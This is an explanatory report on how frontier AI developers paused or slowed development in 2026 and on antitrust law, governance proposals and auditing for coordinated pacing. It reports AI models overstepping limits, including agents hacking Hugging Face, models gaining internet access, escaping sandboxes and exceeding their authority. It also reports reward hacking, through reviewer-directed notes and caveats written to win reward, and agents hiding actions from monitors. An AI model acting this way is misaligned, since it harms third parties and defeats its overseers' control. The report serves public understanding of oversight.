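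That makes it costly for Anthropic to stop growing, but it doesn't rule out slowing its research. In June the company had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than enough to cover a delay of several months. It could also earn money by using research chips to serve customers, as Larsen and Dean propose. But those customers might leave if a rival released a better model in the meantime. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to prefer a slowdown that applies to every company over one it makes alone.

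A public listing adds a daily share price to these pressures. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within days, then rose by about 10% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise isn't evidence that investors welcomed the delay. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead while safety risks are mounting, the Los Angeles Times reports.

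## When have developers held back, and what did it cost them?

Frontier developers have held back more than a dozen times since 2019, mostly in 2026. The best evidence of what a developer would do near AGI would be a case in which the company acted before anything went wrong, slowed its research as well as its releases, gave up a real part of its lead, and let outsiders confirm what it had done. No case so far meets all four conditions.

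### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own version of the full-size model, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

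Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research and didn't release it until March 2023. It said it hadn't wanted to speed up the AI race. The race sped up anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the first widely used chatbot, although nobody knows how popular Claude would have been. This is the best early example of a developer risking a commercial advantage for safety, because no incident had forced Anthropic to wait.

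### The record of 2026

Several of the 2026 cases involve reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers call these tasks and their scoring systems "environments."

| When | What the developer held back | How long | Trigger | What continued | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded some training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training | Signs of cheating | Training from an earlier saved version | Announced six months later |
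| February to June | Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public | About four months | Hacking ability | Internal use and partners' access | Whether it was on sale |
| From April | Anthropic froze changes to RL environments and paused most new product features | About a month for the freeze, longer for features | Faulty environments and growing security risks | Existing products | Announced in August |
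| Before 20 July | OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-running model | Not disclosed | The model got around its restrictions | Use of other models | Announced after limited use resumed |
| July to August | OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Products and other research | Announced after it ended |
| July to 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | Up to about seven weeks | Same attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs | Announced during the hold |
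| From 7 August | OpenAI paused work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Varied | Astra's hacking ability | Work that met the rules | Announced at the start |
| August | Anthropic paused some hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for RL | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Other training | Announced after most RL had resumed |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained internet access | Products, apparently | Restart announced three weeks later |
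| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Whether it was on sale |
| November to January | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Other research and products | Announced 30 November |
| From 30 November | Anthropic adopted a wait before using new frontier models in capability research | 14 days per model | No incident | Safety work and research with older models | Embedded evaluators might check |

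These dates come mostly from the companies, though Reuters relied on a Wall Street Journal report for the shelved release. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Before or after an incident

OpenAI's two longest stops in training both followed incidents. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, but it also paused RL on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company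 then reviewed each type of research to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure environments first, so some capability research had to wait longer.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as promising to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a trained model) for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers could keep using OpenAI's products during the pause.

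This second incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run under stricter rules. The first pause hadn't secured the whole research operation. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and that none gave agents a way onto the internet that was both easy and possible to hide from its monitors.

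Similar incidents triggered Anthropic's summer pauses. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an outside evaluator's hacking tests, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal such a pause and Anthropic was the second.

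Pauses like these are fairly weak evidence that developers are willing to hold back. A company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, so it might pause even if it cared little about longer-term risks. Mowshowitz, discussing Anthropic's costly choices in general, says that circumstances sometimes force the company to act in ways that aren't obvious.

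Both companies could also have extended existing protections earlier. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and its main RL runs, leaving out some other tests and training. Its retrospective tests suggest the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its security but did too little about evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

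OpenAI's response to Astra's test results is better evidence. On 6 August the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, although the attack had probably made OpenAI more cautious. So a threshold that the company had written in advance affected its research almost immediately.

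Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model's development specifically because of concerns about hacking. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had said in April that it wouldn't release Mythos publicly for the same reason, but that decision affected only the model's release.

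Months before it disclosed any break-ins, Anthropic also acted on problems it found in training. In February its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits.

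By spring Anthropic was producing new RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own chains of thought, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and restored those only after its staff had fixed them.

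Anthropic tested the effect of faulty environments by training a model on 80 real ones that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several publicly available Claude models. The experiment gives some reason to think that a month spent repairing environments makes models safer, though Anthropic ran it on its own models.

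The repairs didn't prevent the summer's incidents. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about bad environments. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment this severe. A company can therefore hold back early and in good faith but still miss a serious fault.

The pretraining delay came four months after Anthropic disclosed its three incidents. Amodei says the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and was not responding to an incident or a credible concern about one. The summer's incidents surely influenced that standard, but by November Anthropic was freer to choose whether to delay. On this test, the November delay is the strongest of the year's larger cases.

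### Release or research

Customers waited months for Mythos, but Anthropic could keep using it. As far as the public record shows, the shelved October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is similar, since a company can shelve a public release and still use or improve the model. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a good reason to keep it from customers and perhaps a better one to restrict its use by staff.

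Earlier in the year, OpenAI had suspended internal access to another model, a general-purpose one built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, the model had kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that could interrupt the model partway through a task. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access several weeks before it told the public.

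OpenAI's pauses in training affected research more directly. Together, the two-week and 11-day pauses stopped RL on its most advanced models for 25 days, about a third of the time between late July and 1 October. But they slowed overall research by less than a third, because OpenAI continued other research throughout the summer pause. It also kept running smaller experiments while its largest run was on hold, and used them to test its safeguards. When it restarted that run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

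For its security work in the spring, Anthropic moved some researchers out of pretraining and RL, along with roughly 150 product engineers, and let the work take priority over research where necessary. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. This was more disruptive than withholding a finished model, and Anthropic did it before it knew about the incidents it disclosed in July.

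The November delay slows research too, but by Lifland's estimate it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also assessing whether major new algorithms are safe, and whether people can monitor models that use them, before it adopts them in training. These assessments could slow the company for longer, because if it rejects or postpones a powerful algorithm, it will give up progress that extra computing power may not easily replace.

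### The products that kept coming

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest RL run and less than a month after pausing some work on Astra. By then, the company had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, and Apollo's brief tests had not settled whether the model was aligned.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm low enough for release under its framework. When tested with requests designed to get around restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. The framework doesn't require proof that a model is aligned, so the release followed the company's rules. But OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several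 weeks, and another two weeks of outside testing would have added little to that delay.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown while demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could keep serving existing ones. The pauses in July and August can't have been a response to this shortage, because Astra wasn't yet on sale. The September pause did come during the shortage, and it might have cost OpenAI less if the company could use some idle research chips to serve customers.

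Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Reuters reported. It released two more models in November, three weeks before he announced the training delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical for hacking, around 6 November, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The launch came about five weeks after OpenAI resumed training and less than four weeks before it proposed limits on superintelligence.

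Google kept releasing models too. It launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to iClarified, and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first, according to Business Today. Restricting access may reduce misuse, but there is little public evidence that Google slowed its research.

Altman has answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping. In posts quoted in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. He also said companies should do what they can on their own before turning to governments. A few days earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers, though some might refuse, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

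A company can sell a finished model while delaying the next one without contradicting itself. We can learn almost nothing about the pace of research from a call to slow down or from a product launch soon after it. If Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and waited until January, it slowed down despite the two models it released in between. But if it would not have been ready before January anyway, it gave up nothing, even though it announced a delay.

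### What the delays cost

Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead over other companies' models by withholding Mythos. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its "commercial lead". A company that withholds a finished model can lose customers to a rival without its researchers falling behind, though its research could suffer later if lower revenue meant fewer chips.

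Anthropic still grew extremely quickly during the four months it withheld Mythos. Nobody outside the company can tell what the model would have earned, but as an illustration, a 10% increase in revenue over that period would have been worth roughly $1 billion, based on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion. Losing that much would be a large sacrifice for most companies, but Anthropic could absorb it without slowing its research much.

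In August, OpenAI also said that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would be worth it because it would help people trust American companies to develop AI responsibly. The companies have an interest in making these sacrifices sound large, but it would be surprising if weeks without RL on their best models didn't set them back at all.

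Permanent safeguards may slow research more than temporary pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If that inference made up half of a company's research compute, the company would get about 9% less work from the same chips. Over a year, it would lose about a month of work, nearly three times as much as in an 11-day pause. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI warns that the overhead varies a lot between types of work. Monitoring is still easier to justify to investors than a pause, because it lets research continue.

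A developer that moves staff to safety work also loses their help on other projects for as long as they stay there. Anthropic is now moving 100 or more employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. Some of that work also helps the business, since better security protects its models and methods from theft. A company preparing to train a more valuable model might want to do some of it anyway.

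How much of a typical lead a developer loses depends on how much progress each delay prevented. If a developer led by three months, halting all research for six weeks would use up almost half of its lead, and halting it for 25 days would use up more than a quarter. But by Lifland's estimate, the six-week pretraining delay uses up only about 3%. Anthropic is stopping only one part of its research. If it were stopping all of it, Amodei would be right to call the delay substantial.

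It is hard to tell what rivals gained from these pauses. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and OpenAI launched Astra while Anthropic still had some RL environments on hold. Each model must have been nearly finished before the other company's pause could have helped it. Any gain would show up in later models and would be hard to separate from the other things that affect a company's progress.

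METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year that included the April freeze and the summer pauses, so the pauses look small by comparison. If Anthropic halted all its research for six weeks a year and lost exactly six weeks of progress, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before the doubling. To return to its earlier pace, it would have to stop for half the year.

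Investors showed no obvious alarm at the November delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, the Associated Press reports, though purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise. The company had just raised $81 billion in its flotation, which made a six-week delay much easier to afford. Announcing a long halt while short of money and falling behind a rival would have been a harder test.

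### What outsiders could confirm

Anyone can see whether a company is selling a model, so delays to a public release are easy to check. Pauses in research are much harder to confirm, and developers often disclosed them late. At the end of August, Anthropic revealed its February rollback and April freeze. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause after it ended, and said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October.

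The delay in reporting matters because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what others are doing now. A company that learns in August about a freeze in April can't respond to it. Secrecy may sometimes be reasonable because announcing a flaw before fixing it could help attackers, but a company could still tell a trusted evaluator.

Outsiders have checked some of the surrounding safety work. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that OpenAI hadn't reported. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review also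 didn't independently confirm when training stopped or started.

Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the start date of its next pretraining run and for its original plan to begin in November. The embedded evaluators who have started work at Anthropic could in principle check the new date and the 14-day waiting period, if their access covers training schedules and the internal use of new models. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Evaluators could judge that decision better if Anthropic told them in advance what progress it would need to make before starting training.

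## Can the leading developers slow down together?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

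The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Amodei can delay an Anthropic model without the government's help, but he can't easily find out whether rivals have delayed theirs. The tools the letter calls for are meant to make this easier to check.

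OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it. The company offered to help with government-led work on the tools but gave no date or speed. Altman sounded more urgent on a podcast, where he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

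Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that by mid-September the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* adds that the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not about a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Such an agreement could be illegal.

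### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause would look very much like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

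The legal risk depends on how the pause works. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops work on the model and notifies the other developers, who stop developing similar ones. The developers investigate the capability, look for ways to make it safe, and resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

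Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, because there would be no agreement among them. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier, and a court might condemn it outright. Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

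The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause work. Written commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would help companies detect and deter cheating, as Fudenberg and Koh's model requires, but they would also be a plaintiff's best evidence of an illegal agreement.

Pleading safety might not help either. In the 1970s a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts do sometimes allow for cooperation. In 1984 the Supreme Court didn't automatically condemn limits on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between teams, but it still struck the limits down. Felstead thinks a court might also treat AI differently, since the possible harm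 is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

A company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation, with triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general even if federal officials chose not to sue. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a plaintiff had accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies will have to spend time and money defending the suit, though it isn't evidence that they agreed to anything.

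### What government approval could change

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. They have already opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance on a pause would reassure companies about federal enforcement but wouldn't stop states or customers from suing. Congress could protect companies from those suits too by passing an antitrust exemption.

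Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything and obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He also considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

The companies have asked for different things. Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane said OpenAI and its rivals didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. He may be right about sharing safety methods, which is much less likely to break the law than an agreement to slow development.

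The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, and that the companies seemed to be asking for barriers against new competitors. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much narrower bill. According to NDTV Profit, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Companies could use it to warn each other about a dangerous model, but it doesn't appear to cover a promise to delay one.

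OpenAI's main request to lawmakers was for a single set of rules covering only the few companies with the most capable systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. If Congress wrote such standards into law, the companies would get much of what a private agreement could give them, without the antitrust risk.

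### The proposals compared

The most detailed proposal from a developer is Amodei's outline of a law, which has five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
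3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. Regulators would block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for a limit on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". Amodei's thresholds would let a company continue once it had shown that its model was safe, whereas OpenAI's limit could hold back even a model that did exactly what its developers intended.

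| Proposal | Trigger | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | Using the model to develop its successors | Government, with an agency able to extend the wait |
| Amodei's thresholds | A model crosses a capability threshold without matching safety | Training or releasing the model | Government, with an agency setting the thresholds |
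| OpenAI's rising limit | AI reaches a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards | Further progress in capability | Not specified |
| Larsen and Dean's compute cap | None, since it always applies | Capability research, to 15% of a company's compute | Companies at first, with outside auditors, and perhaps later a regulator |

The plan from Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress combines two of these approaches. It would restrict research resources, as a compute cap does, but only once AI crosses a danger threshold.

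OpenAI's proposal leaves the most undecided. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where it suggested a limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year, backed by an international body that could inspect systems and require audits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power.

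OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct word (strictly, each token). If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity. The score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would need to agree on a common test and keep it out of their training data. A company could also make a model much better at research through later training without lowering its perplexity, and the score doesn't say how far a model exceeds people at any particular job.

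Altman and Brockman would also use other tests, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has started publishing its perplexity scores, even though they are commercially sensitive. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If its rivals published their scores too, each developer could at least see roughly how fast the others were moving.

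A compute cap applies to every company all the time. Lifland (2026) calls this unconditional pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Under a conditional rule, one company may have to stop while another continues, so a company whose model fails a test has a strong reason to dispute the result. Amodei still prefers thresholds to compute caps, though he hasn't proposed any threshold values.

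Many people who fear superintelligence think all of this is too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a better comparison. Even if AI became dangerous only after six more generations of Claude, the six waits would total only 84 days, and research with older models would continue throughout.

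### What embedded evaluators can see

In any joint slowdown, each company needs a way to know that the others are complying. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in the companies the key step toward this. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has brought in its first evaluators, and Altman has backed the idea.

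An evaluator with an employee's access could check Anthropic's 14-day wait by looking up when training finished, finding the first time a researcher's coding agent used the model, and asking the research team about anything suspicious in between. An outsider who tested only the finished model would not have this information.

Evaluators could still miss a project that managers kept to a small group, because most employees wouldn't know about it either. Evaluators also couldn't review everything that thousands of AI agents do, so they would have to rely on samples and on automated monitors that the company probably built. And they can only check companies that let them in. If Anthropic has evaluators and a rival doesn't, the rival can learn that Anthropic is keeping its promise, but Anthropic learns nothing about the rival.

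Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But supervisors have legal powers over the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators work there with its permission. Even legal powers help only if supervisors use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them.

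### How compute disclosure works

Auditors can also check what a company does with its chips. Larsen and Dean propose a procedure with three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. For some kinds of work it also logs the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much compute is idle.
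3. It publishes the share that went to each use, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

The auditor has to check separately whether the jobs in the log are what the company claims and whether the company has chips that aren't in the log.

A data centre with 100,000 identical chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs and recorded idle time add up to only 2.2 million, the missing 200,000 chip-hours equal about 8,300 chips running all day, and the auditor can ask where they went. Electricity use provides another check, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

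These checks don't reveal undeclared data centres or chips that a company rents through another firm. Auditors would need sales records from chip makers and cloud providers to find those. If a company under a 15% cap hid extra chips equal to 5% of its declared total, it could do a third more capability research than the cap allowed.

Mislabelled work is harder to detect because the boundary is vague. Larsen and Dean's cap includes safety work that also improves capabilities, so developers can't use the easiest excuse, that the work is for safety. But they admit they can't define this category precisely. Work for customers could also hide research. A friendly outside firm might use a company's public model to do AI research and pass the results back, or a company might use a rival's model for its own research. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to rule out both to enforce a waiting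 period.

Small experiments are the easiest to miss. A test on eight chips for a day uses 192 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the data centre's daily total. A rule that delays only large training runs would still allow thousands of such tests, and Lifland warns that their results would create an overhang. A cap on all capability research would limit their number if the company labelled them honestly.

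Evaluators and auditors could each catch some of what the other misses. An auditor might notice that a project labelled as safety work had suddenly tripled its use of chips, and an evaluator could then ask the team what it was doing. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off needs some version of compute disclosure, including proposals that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised only to monitor its models could run them unmonitored on hidden chips.

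A company could start disclosing its compute use without waiting for rivals or promising to slow down. But it would reveal something about its strategy, and it would gain little assurance until others did the same.

### The politics in December 2026

President Trump opposes a slowdown. On 14 September he posted a series of messages attacking the idea and dismissed fears of existential risk as a scam, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim. Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

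The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so by itself it does little to slow anyone down. It may matter more as a start on verification, because a company that has already opened its records to an outside auditor would need less time to comply if a later president or Congress imposed a limit.

Congress had several bills to consider. Asianet Newsable describes a Senate proposal from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers of advanced models to have safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI said it supported both this and a House proposal from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and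 Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Congress had little time left to pass a law, however. The House left Washington in mid-September until after the November elections, and Newspim expected the brief session that followed to concentrate on defence spending. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of a law on 30 November. Trump could also veto whatever Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

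States can act sooner. OpenAI has endorsed safety laws in several states and hopes the states will converge on common rules that Congress can later adopt. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. But states would struggle to enforce a common speed limit on companies whose staff and data centres are spread across the country.

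Public opinion seems to be less of an obstacle than the president. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The incidents of 2026 have probably increased concern since then. But respondents were only agreeing with a general statement, and their support might fall if a slowdown seemed to threaten jobs, share prices or the American lead over China.

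### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics from several political camps suspect that the big companies want rules to keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for government power over dangerous models would draw this accusation. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. From the antitrust side, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

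Amodei and Lehane both reply that their rules would apply only to frontier companies, not to start-ups. Lehane adds that frontier developers now largely write their own safety rules, so public standards would take power away from them. Fortune (2026) answers Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

These replies work better for some proposals than for others. A waiting period affects the leader most, because the leader has to go without the best new model, and the delay may help the companies behind catch up. A compute cap set as a percentage would tend to preserve the existing order, because the company with the most chips could still do the most research. An antitrust exemption is the most open to abuse, because rivals allowed to agree on the pace of research might also agree to release fewer products or raise prices. Felstead wants to make safety cooperation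 easier but opposes a general exemption for this reason.

A company can also gain from a rule that is good for the public. Anthropic would benefit from a law that slowed its rivals while it delayed its own model, whether or not the law made people safer. Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to have independent officials write the thresholds than to have no thresholds.

### Earlier examples of collective restraint

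In March 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, and no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

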